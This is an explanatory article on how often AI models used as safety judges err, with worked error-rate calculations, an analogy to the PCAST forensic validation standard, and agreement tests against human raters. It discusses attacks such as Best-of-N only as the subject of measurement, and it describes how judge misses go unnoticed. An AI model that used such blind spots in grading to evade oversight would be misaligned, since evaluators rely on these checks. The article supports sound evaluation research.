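# Known error rates for AI models used as judges in safety evaluations

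## AI judges and the errors they make

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI model, called the target model. In a safety evaluation, the judge reads each of the target model's answers and returns a verdict on whether it is harmful or false. Here, "judge" also includes the prompt, the grading instructions (the rubric) and the settings, because changing any of them can change the verdicts.

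Using a large language model (LLM) to grade another model's answers is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and it is now the normal way to grade safety tests. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) describe it as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. OpenAI used grading models to check whether GPT-5's answers broke company policy, and published the results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests. Published safety scores therefore depend on the grader as well as the model. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses a "safe completion rate" as the main metric for its hardest prompts, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, partly because the graders change over time.

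Safety evaluations use AI judges mainly because there are too many outputs for people to grade. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) says that human grading would be ideal but is infeasible at scale. For example, the "Best-of-N" attack sends a target model up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of one harmful request and keeps the response that looks most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) included this attack in an audit of judges against human labels. Even with paid labellers, the auditors could afford to review only outputs that a judge had already flagged.

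*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) identifies four common justifications for using AI judges: they can stand in for human raters, they are capable evaluators, they scale, and they are cheap. The paper treats all four as assumptions that still need support.

### The forms a verdict takes

A judge can grade one answer at a time, compare two, or rank a list, with or without a correct answer for reference. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers all of these cases by defining a judge as a function that takes one or more samples plus a context (instructions, criteria, examples) and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale.

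*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) is a typical example of a study that uses an AI judge to assess harm. It tested whether GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus would help with harmful requests in English and in Hausa, a West African language, and whether the tense of the request made a difference. One past-tense request asked how students cheated in supervised exams five years ago. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each of 1,440 responses SAFE or UNSAFE and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. Its rubric listed features of an unsafe response, such as step-by-step instructions for causing harm, or historical detail precise enough to use today. Detailed instructions counted as unsafe even if they followed a disclaimer.

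Judging truthfulness often takes more steps, since a single answer can mix true and false claims. In one of its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI had an earlier model, o3, list the factual claims in each response. It then gave the claims, in batches of ten, to another instance of o3, which looked them up on the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. This method gives an error rate per claim.

Scores and comparisons need more interpretation. The judge that selected outputs for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scores each response's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the auditors counted anything above 0.5 as harmful. A lower cut-off would catch more harm but raise more false alarms. The form of the verdict can also matter, as *Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows in a study of AI answers to questions about Korean law. When GPT-4o graded its own answers as right or wrong against an official answer, 59% passed, but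 when it chose between its own answer and the official one, it preferred its own 17.5% of the time. These figures can both be right, because an answer may be correct and still worse than an expert's.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that most safety evaluations end in a single choice between safe and unsafe. The standard error measures apply to these verdicts.

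### Counting the errors

Measuring a judge's errors requires something to measure against. A reference label is the answer that evaluators take as correct for a given output, and it usually comes from human raters. A verdict is positive when the judge finds the output harmful or untrue, much as a medical test is positive when it finds a disease. Each output then falls into one of four cells. Said and Sani had two safety experts label 270 of the 1,440 responses, and the comparison with the judge works out like this:

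| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 168 true positives | 10 false positives | 178 |
| Judge: harmless | 26 false negatives | 66 true negatives | 92 |
| Total | 194 | 76 | 270 |

All the basic measures come from this table. They differ mainly in the total that goes under the fraction.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | share of all verdicts that match the reference label | 234 / 270 = 86.7% |
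| False positive rate | share of truly harmless outputs that the judge flags | 10 / 76 = 13.2% |
| False negative rate | share of truly harmful outputs that the judge misses | 26 / 194 = 13.4% |
| Specificity | one minus the false positive rate | 66 / 76 = 86.8% |
| Sensitivity | one minus the false negative rate | 168 / 194 = 86.6% |
| Precision | share of positive verdicts that are correct | 168 / 178 = 94.4% |
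| Base rate | share of all outputs that really are harmful | 194 / 270 = 71.9% |

For a test of truthfulness, "untrue" replaces "harmful" throughout.

Said and Sani report a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, far below the 13% in the table, because they divide both kinds of error by all 270 responses. The table divides false positives by the actual negatives and false negatives by the actual positives. Said and Sani report 234 matches, which leaves 36 errors, and their two rates correspond to 10 false positives and 26 false negatives. Their precision of 94.4% implies about 168 true positives. Rounding allows 167 to 170, and both error rates in the table stay near 13% across that range.

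Readers can spot this mistake without reconstructing any counts. A judge's overall error rate is a weighted average of its false positive and false negative rates, so it must lie between them. This judge disagreed with the experts on 13.3% of responses, which is higher than both published rates, so the three figures cannot all be correct.

The published figures understate the judge's error rates. Said and Sani write that it misses one violation in ten, but it missed 26 of 194, more than one in eight. They also describe it as rarely too strict, yet it flagged 10 of the 76 harmless responses, again more than one in eight. The 3.7% figure is low mostly because the sample contained few harmless responses. The small number also makes the false positive rate uncertain. If the 76 responses are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 23%.

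The choice of denominator matters even more when the same judge grades a better-behaved model. Suppose 50 of that model's 1,000 responses are harmful and (generously) that the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would catch about 43 of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 125 of the 950 harmless ones. Anyone who took 3.7% for the false positive rate would have expected only 35 false alarms. The evaluators would report that 17% of responses were harmful when the truth was 5%. Precision would drop from 94% to 26% without any change in the judge, so precision in one test is a poor guide to precision in another test with a different base rate.

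Misses made up 9.6% of the whole sample and false alarms 3.7%, which accounts for the gap of about 6 percentage points between the experts' harm rate of 71.9% and the judge's 65.9%. Said and Sani conclude that their overall attack success rate of 64.8%, the share of harmful requests for which the judge found a harmful answer, is a lower bound. That is reasonable for the full set of responses but may not hold for every part of it. With both error rates near 13%, misses outnumber false alarms only where more than about half of the responses are harmful. The judge flagged 42.8% of the responses to future-tense requests, and if its error rates were the same there, that figure is slightly too high.

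### What each error costs

Missed harm gives false reassurance. Eiras and colleagues tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful by a majority vote of human raters. ShieldGemma had the lowest false positive rate of the four, 10%, but it missed half of the harmful responses. WildGuard missed 2% and had a false positive rate of 12%. Now take an attack that really draws harmful answers 80% of the time. With those error rates, ShieldGemma would put its success at 42% and WildGuard at 81%. A developer who used only ShieldGemma would think the target model about half as vulnerable as it is, and nothing in the result would hint at a problem. Eiras and colleagues warn of this "false sense of security" when attack success looks low. (With 50 responses in each class, one response moves a rate by two percentage points, so small differences between the judges mean little.)

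False alarms inflate attack success rates. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers checked 6,642 responses that a judge had flagged as harmful and found that 1,437 were harmful, a precision of 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). In one comparison, adjusting attack success rates for precision moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. Ranking attacks by a judge's raw verdicts can therefore favour the attack that produces the most false alarms. The audit gives no false negative rate for this judge, because nobody labelled the responses it had not flagged.

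The agreement rate alone does not reveal which of these problems a judge has. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether storing past emails leads AI office assistants to leak private information or exceed their authority. A human annotator checked the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 responses that drew on memory. They agreed on 86.7%, the same rate as in Said and Sani's check, but this judge missed only 2 of 177 unsafe responses and flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. It rated 33.6% of the responses unsafe, against 20.7% for the annotator. Many of its false alarms treated routine office work as a violation, and some described things that were not in the response, such as a leak about a patient who was never named there.

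Those false alarms also inflated the apparent effect of memory. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses that assistants wrote without memory, compared with 16.5% of those written with it. It attributed 161 violations to memory, while the annotator found 81. *Remembering More, Risking More* therefore treats its violation rates as upper bounds. It also argues that the errors cannot explain why violations rise as memory grows, since none of the causes of error depends on the amount stored. That may well be right, but the higher error rate with memory is a reason to check the judge separately at each memory length.

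In tests of truthfulness, false alarms make a model look less accurate than it is. *Beyond Case Law* reports 88.3% agreement between its judge and human raters on GPT-4o's answers, with "false negatives" at 10.8% of all answers and "false positives" at 0.9%. The study counts a correct answer as the positive result. If an untrue answer is the positive instead, the labels swap and the 10.8% become false alarms. These are answers that the raters accepted and the judge rejected, for instance because they were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. The judge rejected 15% of the answers the raters accepted (the false positive rate) and accepted about 3% of the answers they rejected (the false negative rate). Overall, the raters found 28% of the answers wrong and the judge found 38% wrong.

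| | Said and Sani | *Remembering More, Risking More* | *Beyond Case Law* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| False positive rate | 13.2% | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| False negative rate | 13.4% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Precision | 94.4% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Harmful or untrue, by human label | 71.9% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| Harmful or untrue, by judge | 65.9% | 33.6% | 37.9% |

### When a verdict counts as evidence

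Every figure in that table is measured against human labels, which can be wrong. When OpenAI compared another of its factuality graders with human raters, the two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more factual errors than the raters did. If so, some of the grader's apparent errors were the raters' errors.

Many evaluators do not ask when a judge's verdict counts as evidence about the target model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing pipelines either take the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, despite known error rates. Evaluators who do ask give four main answers.

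One standard for trusting an AI judge comes from forensic science, which has faced the same problem with fingerprint and firearms examiners. Under this standard, a verdict counts only after a black-box study, which gives the judge many cases with known answers and counts its errors without examining how it decides. Another standard accepts a judge that agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses it to defend a judge that matched two human raters on 76.5% and 77.0% of claims, when the raters matched each other on 73.0%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes a statistical approach, in which an unreliable judge is still usable if evaluators estimate its error rates on a calibration set, a batch of outputs with both human and judge labels, and account for those errors in the final result.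 Chehbouni and colleagues make a more basic argument, that a judge's scores mean little until evaluators have defined what they are trying to measure and shown that the human labels measure it too.

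## The view that only tests on known answers make a verdict evidence

The strictest standard for AI judges derives from the rules American courts use to decide when a jury may hear an expert's opinion. From 1923, the leading test was whether the expert's technique had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts with one based on scientific reliability. Under *Daubert*, a trial court considers whether anyone has tested the technique, whether the work has passed peer review, what standards control its use, how widely the relevant scientists accept it, and its "known or potential rate of error".

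*Daubert* made the error rate one of five factors and left courts free to weigh them. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further in its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, arguing that nothing can replace a measured error rate for "feature-comparison" methods. Examiners use these methods to judge whether a sample from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, a bullet or a hair, came from the same source as a sample linked to a suspect. Without a suitable estimate of accuracy, PCAST wrote, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless: it has no probative value".

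Wrongful convictions prompted this view. By 2016, DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States, and roughly half of their cases involved expert testimony that relied on untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy. In one of them, an FBI analyst testified that hair from a stocking mask matched Santae Tribble's "in all microscopic characteristics". Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison before DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs was his and that one came from a dog.

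"No probative value" sounds extreme, but it follows from how a verdict changes the odds. PCAST quotes a 1991 court opinion on DNA: a jury that hears only that two patterns match cannot tell whether such patterns are as common as pictures with two eyes or as rare as the Mona Lisa. In numbers, the strength of a positive verdict is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, a ratio called the Bayes factor (B). If O is the odds against a positive before the verdict, then:

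precision = B / (B + O)

Said and Sani's judge flags 86.6% of harmful responses and 13.2% of harmless ones, so B is about 6.6. At a base rate of 5%, O is 19 and the precision is again 26%. A false positive rate of 1% would raise the precision to 82%. If the judge flagged harmful and harmless responses equally often, B would be 1 and its verdicts would be no evidence of harm. A reader who knows neither rate cannot tell which of these three judges produced a verdict.

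### Objective and subjective methods

PCAST divided forensic methods into two types. An objective method defines each step in enough measurable detail that software, or a person using little or no judgment, can carry it out. The standard example is DNA analysis of a sample from one person. The laboratory measures the lengths of certain DNA fragments and declares a match if the lists from two samples agree. Researchers can validate such a method one step at a time.

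A subjective method leaves important steps to human judgment, such as deciding which features of a smudged fingerprint matter and how much similarity is enough. Nobody can inspect those steps directly, so PCAST treated them as a black box inside the examiner's head. It accepted only black-box studies with many examiners and many cases as a way to validate such a method.

Being software does not make an AI judge objective in this sense. A filter that flags any response containing a listed phrase would be objective. Applying Said and Sani's rubric meant deciding whether historical detail was precise enough to use today, and no formula defines "precise enough". The model has to use something like judgment, and reading its weights does not reveal the rule it applied.

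The council also required testing for software. In an addendum answering critics of its report, PCAST (2017) considered programs that estimate whether a person's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. Two competing programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, had reached different conclusions in a New York murder case about whether a sample contained a tiny share (about 1%) of the defendant's DNA. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, argued that empirical testing was unnecessary because the mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. The council disagreed because, although the mathematics was sound, using it required assumptions about DNA profiles, and wrong assumptions give wrong results. A method can be called valid only within the range of its test cases, and the council found adequate evidence only for three-person mixtures in which the person of interest contributed at least 20%, far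 more than the share at issue in New York.

### Two kinds of validity

PCAST used "foundational validity" for whether a method can work at all. Empirical studies must show that the method is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same result), reproducible (different examiners do) and accurate, both for samples that share a source and for samples that do not. They must measure each of these, and the results must be good enough for the intended use. For use in court, the council held that the false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps well below. The judges in Said and Sani, *Remembering More, Risking More* and *Beyond Case Law*, with false positive rates between 13% and 17%, would all fail. But that ceiling is for testimony that can convict a person, and a safety evaluation that reports an average over thousands of responses might tolerate more error if the judge's error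 rate is known.

"Validity as applied" concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can apply the method reliably, and the laboratory notes must show that they did so in this case. The examiner must also report the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, and show that the samples in the validation studies were relevant to the case. Evaluators who held an AI judge to this standard would keep its prompts and raw verdicts for others to inspect, publish both rates beside the result, and show that the outputs in the test resembled the ones they later graded.

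The strict view depends on what counts as one examiner. PCAST wanted each individual tested because studies had found considerable differences in accuracy between people using the same method. For AI, the individual is a fixed combination of model version, prompt, rubric and settings, and changing any of these creates a new, untested examiner. A good result for LLM judges in general would support the method but would not qualify a particular judge, just as a good study of fingerprint examiners does not qualify a particular examiner. OpenAI's graders change from one system card to the next, and on the strict view each change calls for a new test, with the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the old error rate still holds.

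### Why a long record is not enough

Forensic examiners traditionally relied on experience. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had "an error rate of one per every 11 million cases". The FBI had made 11 million identifications over 11 years and knew of one mistake. PCAST pointed out that this calculation assumes every mistake was discovered. In casework the right answer is usually unknown, so most mistakes would go unnoticed. The FBI's own tests on known cases later indicated error rates of roughly one in several hundred.

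Experience teaches examiners less than they may think, since they rarely find out which of their identifications were wrong. PCAST also refused to accept accreditation, certification, written protocols or codes of ethics as proof of validity, noting that pseudosciences have them too. It found the firearms examiners' official theory circular, because examiners may declare a common origin when two marks are in "sufficient agreement", and agreement is sufficient when the examiner considers a different origin a practical impossibility.

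An AI judge can build up an equally uninformative record. A developer might use one to grade a million responses and hear of few mistakes, because when the judge passes a harmful response as safe, the error goes unnoticed unless someone rereads the response. In the audit for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, nobody reread the responses that the judge had passed as safe. A detailed rubric or a persuasive written rationale doesn't show how often the judge is wrong either, just as an examiner's training and confidence don't show how often the examiner is wrong.

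### Six conditions for a validation study

PCAST listed six conditions that a study must meet to establish foundational validity. Most of them also apply to AI judges, though some give awkward results.

1. The study needs many examiners and a large collection of samples that represent real cases in quality and origin. Clean fingerprints say little about smudged ones. A judge's test set should likewise contain the languages, attacks and types of target model that it will meet in the evaluation, including the garbled text that some attacks produce. "Many examiners" translates less easily. If evaluators will use only one fixed judge, they need many cases and repeated runs of that judge more than they need other judges.

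2. Neither the examiner nor anyone dealing with the examiner may have information about the correct answer. A judge's prompt must therefore give no hint of the label, and the test cases should not have been in the model's training data. Hints can also come from the design. Some firearms studies always included the true source among the options, and PCAST found that they had underestimated false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold. A test in which every pair of responses contains exactly one harmful response would give a judge similar help.

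3. Researchers must fix the design and the analysis in advance. For a judge this includes the rubric, the cut-off score and the treatment of "unsure" verdicts. Evaluators often improve a rubric by looking at where the judge and the human labels disagree. That is a sensible way to build a judge, but the error rate then has to come from fresh cases.

4. People with no stake in the outcome must conduct or oversee the study. That rules out a developer testing, on its own, the judge that will grade its own model.

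5. Other scientists must be able to see the data, software and results. For a judge, that means the outputs, reference labels, verdicts, prompt and model version. This sits uneasily with the condition on blinding, because published test cases can end up in the training data of the next model. Some harmful outputs are also unsafe to publish. A partial way out is to release the cases after the test, as PCAST recommended for examiners' proficiency tests, and write new ones for the next judge.

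6. Several studies by separate groups must reach similar conclusions. PCAST took this literally: it judged that firearms analysis fell short because only one properly designed study existed. Few AI judges would last long enough to pass. By the time a second group had finished, the evaluators might well have moved to a newer model. One compromise would be to ask for several independent studies of a type of judge and one good test of each new version, which resembles the council's own split between foundational validity and proficiency testing.

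### How many cases a test needs

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. PCAST asked examiners to report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the bound:

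p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 cases the bound is 26%, and for 100 it is 3%. To claim a rate below 1%, evaluators need about 299 cases without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. One mistake raises the requirement to 473 cases. For quick estimates with no errors, 3 divided by the number of cases comes close. The same method applies to error rates that studies of AI judges have published:

| Test | Errors / cases | Measured rate | Upper 95% bound |
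|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 10 | 0 / 10 | 0% | 26% |
| No errors in 25 | 0 / 25 | 0% | 11% |
| No errors in 100 | 0 / 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| No errors in 299 | 0 / 299 | 0% | 1.0% |
| WildGuard's misses (Eiras and colleagues) | 1 / 50 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Misses in *Remembering More, Risking More* | 2 / 177 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| False alarms in Said and Sani | 10 / 76 | 13.2% | 21% |

Evaluators can measure false positives only on harmless outputs and misses only on harmful ones, so showing that both rates are under 1% takes about 600 verdicts without an error, half of them on harmful outputs. If evaluators draw outputs at random from a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time, they must label about 6,000 to find the 299 harmful ones they need. They can save work by seeking out or writing harmful examples, but they must then show that these resemble the harmful outputs the model produces.

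The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A hundred rewordings of one request for a bomb recipe are closer to one case than to a hundred, because a judge that misreads one may misread them all. PCAST raised a similar worry about some studies of four- and five-person DNA mixtures, in which all the mixtures came from the DNA of a few sets of people, in some cases just one set.

Calculating an error rate also requires a rule for inconclusive answers. PCAST gave the extreme example of a method that returns 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. Dividing by all the tests gives an error rate of 1%, yet every conclusion the method reached was wrong. PCAST therefore told examiners to leave inconclusive results out of the total when they report a false positive rate to a jury. Error rates for an AI judge that can answer "unsure" should be calculated the same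 way and reported with a count of its "unsure" answers.

### Objections from forensic science

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest organisation of US prosecutors, wrote to President Obama of its "substantial concern" about the logic of PCAST's report. The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science must meet high standards, but the Department of Justice said PCAST had ignored numerous studies that appeared to meet its criteria. PCAST asked for these studies and reviewed more than 400 papers cited by 26 respondents. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

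Many forensic organisations also maintained that a method's validity could be established without testing, but according to PCAST, none named another way to establish it. Fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when evidence is missing. The council replied that doctors act for a patient's benefit and with the patient's consent, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. Hair examiners conceded that nobody knew their error rate but denied that this made the discipline less scientific, whereas the council considered the concession decisive.

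A more practical objection is that laboratories check their work. A second examiner may verify an identification before it goes to court, so a study of examiners working alone could overstate the errors that survive. PCAST valued good professional practice but insisted that it "can never establish" a method's validity. Checks may well remove errors, and a test can measure how many by putting known cases through the whole procedure, checks included. Other influences could make a study understate errors. PCAST warned that better examiners are more likely to volunteer for studies, and that people perform differently when they know they are being tested. In AI evaluations, the usual extra check is a person who reviews what the judge has flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch anything the judge missed.

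Critics can also object that a study measures the individuals who took part, and cannot give an error rate for a whole discipline or for the case at hand. PCAST answered part of this by requiring both foundational studies, which estimate how a method performs across many examiners, and proficiency tests, which test the individual examiner. On the particular case, it noted that medicine reports error rates even though they may not perfectly fit a given patient. The objection is weaker against AI judges than against people, because evaluators can test the same judge that will grade their outputs, then run it unchanged.

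PCAST conceded the most on research priorities. The fingerprint specialists feared that a demand for black-box studies would use up the money for making their method objective. The council agreed that once such studies have established a subjective method, further studies are probably worth less than work on an objective replacement. A discipline with no such studies could also stop offering testimony based on its subjective method and develop an objective one instead. Evaluators sometimes have that option too. For instance, they can run code to see whether it works instead of asking an AI judge.

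### How far the courts have followed

Courts have adopted only part of this standard. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts changes to the federal evidence rules for the judiciary's advisory committee, recounts proposing a rule that would have required forensic methods to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", as shown by empirical studies. The committee rejected it, partly because it overlapped with the existing rule on experts and singled out one field. Under the official note to the 2023 amendment, courts should receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate "where possible". Capra adds that most courts have generally kept to precedent despite PCAST's findings.

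The same committee has since considered AI output. Existing rules require expert witnesses to show that the AI tools they use are reliable. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reports the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's view that no rule squarely stops a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft rule that would apply the standards for expert testimony to such output. Under its explanatory note, a court would consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the court should usually find that its reliability remains unproven, but validation studies that show a low error rate can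 overcome this. PCAST treats subjective methods similarly.

In May 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts before putting the revised draft forward. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. None of these rules would bind a company that publishes safety scores, so the only reason to apply PCAST's standard to AI judges is the reasoning behind it.

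### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The central argument also applies to AI judges. Like a fingerprint examiner, an AI judge reaches verdicts by steps that nobody can fully inspect, and its everyday work does not reveal its mistakes. In some respects, it is easier to test than an examiner. The FBI's fingerprint study needed 169 examiners, whereas an evaluator can put thousands of cases through an AI judge and repeat the run. PCAST thought laboratories should ideally slip test cases into examiners' normal work without their knowledge, but that it was not yet realistic to require this. Evaluators can do this with an AI judge by mixing labelled outputs in with the rest.

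PCAST gave special weight to false positives because they can send innocent people to prison. In a safety evaluation, a false negative can be worse because it may help a dangerous model pass, so the upper bound on the false negative rate deserves at least as much attention. A court must also decide about one defendant, while most evaluations report a rate across many outputs, and evaluators can correct that rate if they know how often the AI judge errs.

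The analogy with forensics is weakest on known answers. Researchers who fire a gun know which gun the bullet came from. FBI scientists used DNA to check hair comparisons from real cases and found that 11% of the 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a known sample came from someone else. Some tests of truthfulness have answers of this kind, such as a date in an official record, but tests of harmfulness usually don't. Their reference labels come from people, often by majority vote. PCAST objected to a very similar practice in commercial proficiency tests for forensic examiners, where the leading provider scored answers against the consensus of the participants. If the standard is applied strictly, a judge of checkable facts could be certified, but most verdicts on harm would remain unproven unless agreement among people can substitute for a known answer.

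## The view that agreement with human raters is enough

Most verdicts on harm cannot be checked against a known answer. In such cases human judgment defines the correct label, as Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) put it in *AltRA-Test*. If so, an AI judge cannot have an error rate of the kind PCAST demanded, and the best available check is whether it agrees with people.

People also disagree with each other. Suppose two careful raters give the same verdict on 80% of responses. An AI judge that agrees with each of them 80% of the time performs like a third careful rater, and a 95% agreement requirement would disqualify the humans too. Anyone who accepts a safety result graded by those raters has little reason to reject one graded by the judge.

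### From MT-Bench to safety judges

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 also compared the answers. When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time.

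Those figures leave out ties. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed with the order. The 85% therefore excludes those pairs and covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots being compared were similarly good and nearly 100% when one was much better, so a test set full of lopsided pairs would raise any judge's agreement rate.

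Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, and found 87% agreement when ties were excluded. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports a similar comparison for the newer GPT-4.1, which picked the same winner as the human 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times, or 68% agreement. GPT-4.1 saw each pair in only one order and rarely declared a tie, so it picked winners in close pairs that the earlier method would often have excluded. This may explain much of the gap, though the conversations also differed.

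Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their MT-Bench study "largely neglects safety", but they expected similar methods to work for harmlessness with a different prompt. Judges built for safety soon followed. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a small Meta model that sorts prompts and responses into risk categories. The model matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public datasets, OpenAI's moderation test set and ToxicChat. This comparison with other tools doesn't establish that the model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

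HarmBench (2024) tests whether models comply with harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime or harassment. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes its human-labelled set as containing 596 responses from 24 models, each labelled by three people. Evaluators can therefore compare a judge's disagreements with the raters to the raters' disagreements with each other. StrongREJECT, another 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, so checking its grader means comparing scores as well as yes-or-no labels.

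### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Percentage agreement can be badly misleading when harm is rare. If human raters find 20 of 1,000 responses harmful and an AI judge calls every response harmless, the judge agrees with the raters 98% of the time but misses all 20 harmful responses.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

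Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned verdicts at random but kept their usual proportion of harmful ones. For the broken judge, chance agreement is also 98%, so κ is 0. A perfect judge would score 1. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of raters.

Kappa identifies the broken judge but doesn't show which kind of error a working judge makes. The judges in Said and Sani and in *Remembering More, Risking More* have nearly the same kappa (0.69 and 0.67, calculated from the published counts), although Said and Sani's judge misses far more harm. Kappa also changes with the base rate of harmful answers. If Said and Sani's judge had the same error rates on a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time, its kappa would drop to about 0.35.

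For judges that give scores, researchers often measure agreement with rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks the outputs by the judge's scores and by the human scores, then correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no consistent relationship. Rank correlation suits a study that only needs to know which outputs are worse, but it ignores the level of the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that rates every response 0.3 lower than people do has a perfect rank correlation, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would pass every response that people scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

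None of these measures has an agreed pass mark. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, used GPT-5.4-mini to grade AI models' proposed solutions to scientific problems, and called its agreement with human graders "moderate". The word has no fixed numerical meaning, and readers could disagree about whether moderate agreement is enough to justify using the judge.

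### A test for replacing a human rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to replace such labels with a statistical rule. They recommend at least three human raters, whose labels overlap on a sample of outputs. The test then runs as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each output, compare how well the judge and the absent rater agree with the remaining raters.
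2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the absent rater, and how often the absent rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the human's figure, because the judge is cheaper. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

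The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. Between 50 and 100 outputs are usually enough, though a margin of 0.1 may require up to 150.

The choice of margin can determine whether a judge passes. Suppose three experts label 100 responses and, compared with each expert, the judge does equally well on 80, worse on 15 and better on 5. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 85% of responses, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 95%. The judge passes with a margin of 0.2, because its 85% only has to exceed 75%, but fails with a margin of 0.1, because it would have to exceed 85%. The larger margin therefore lets the judge pass as a replacement for experts who outperformed it three times as often as it outperformed them.

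Calderon and colleagues defend the larger margin for experts by saying that experts cost more and are harder to find. They add that the choice should also depend on how serious mistakes would be. In a safety evaluation, that is a reason for a small margin even when experts supply the labels. In their experiments, almost every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and almost every model failed with one below 0.05, so readers can learn very little from a pass unless the study also reports the margin.

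They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. With a basic prompt, none of the six models won against even one of the three experts. This doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts, because the sample was small and the test places the burden of proof on the judge. But it shows that even when a model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, that may not be enough evidence to justify replacing a rater with the model.

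A judge can do well on the basic test, as on percentage agreement, by always giving the most common label. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. A model that always gave the top score would pass the test with 89% accuracy, despite having almost no correlation with the experts. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the outputs so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Safety evaluators would need this weighted version if their target models mostly behave well.

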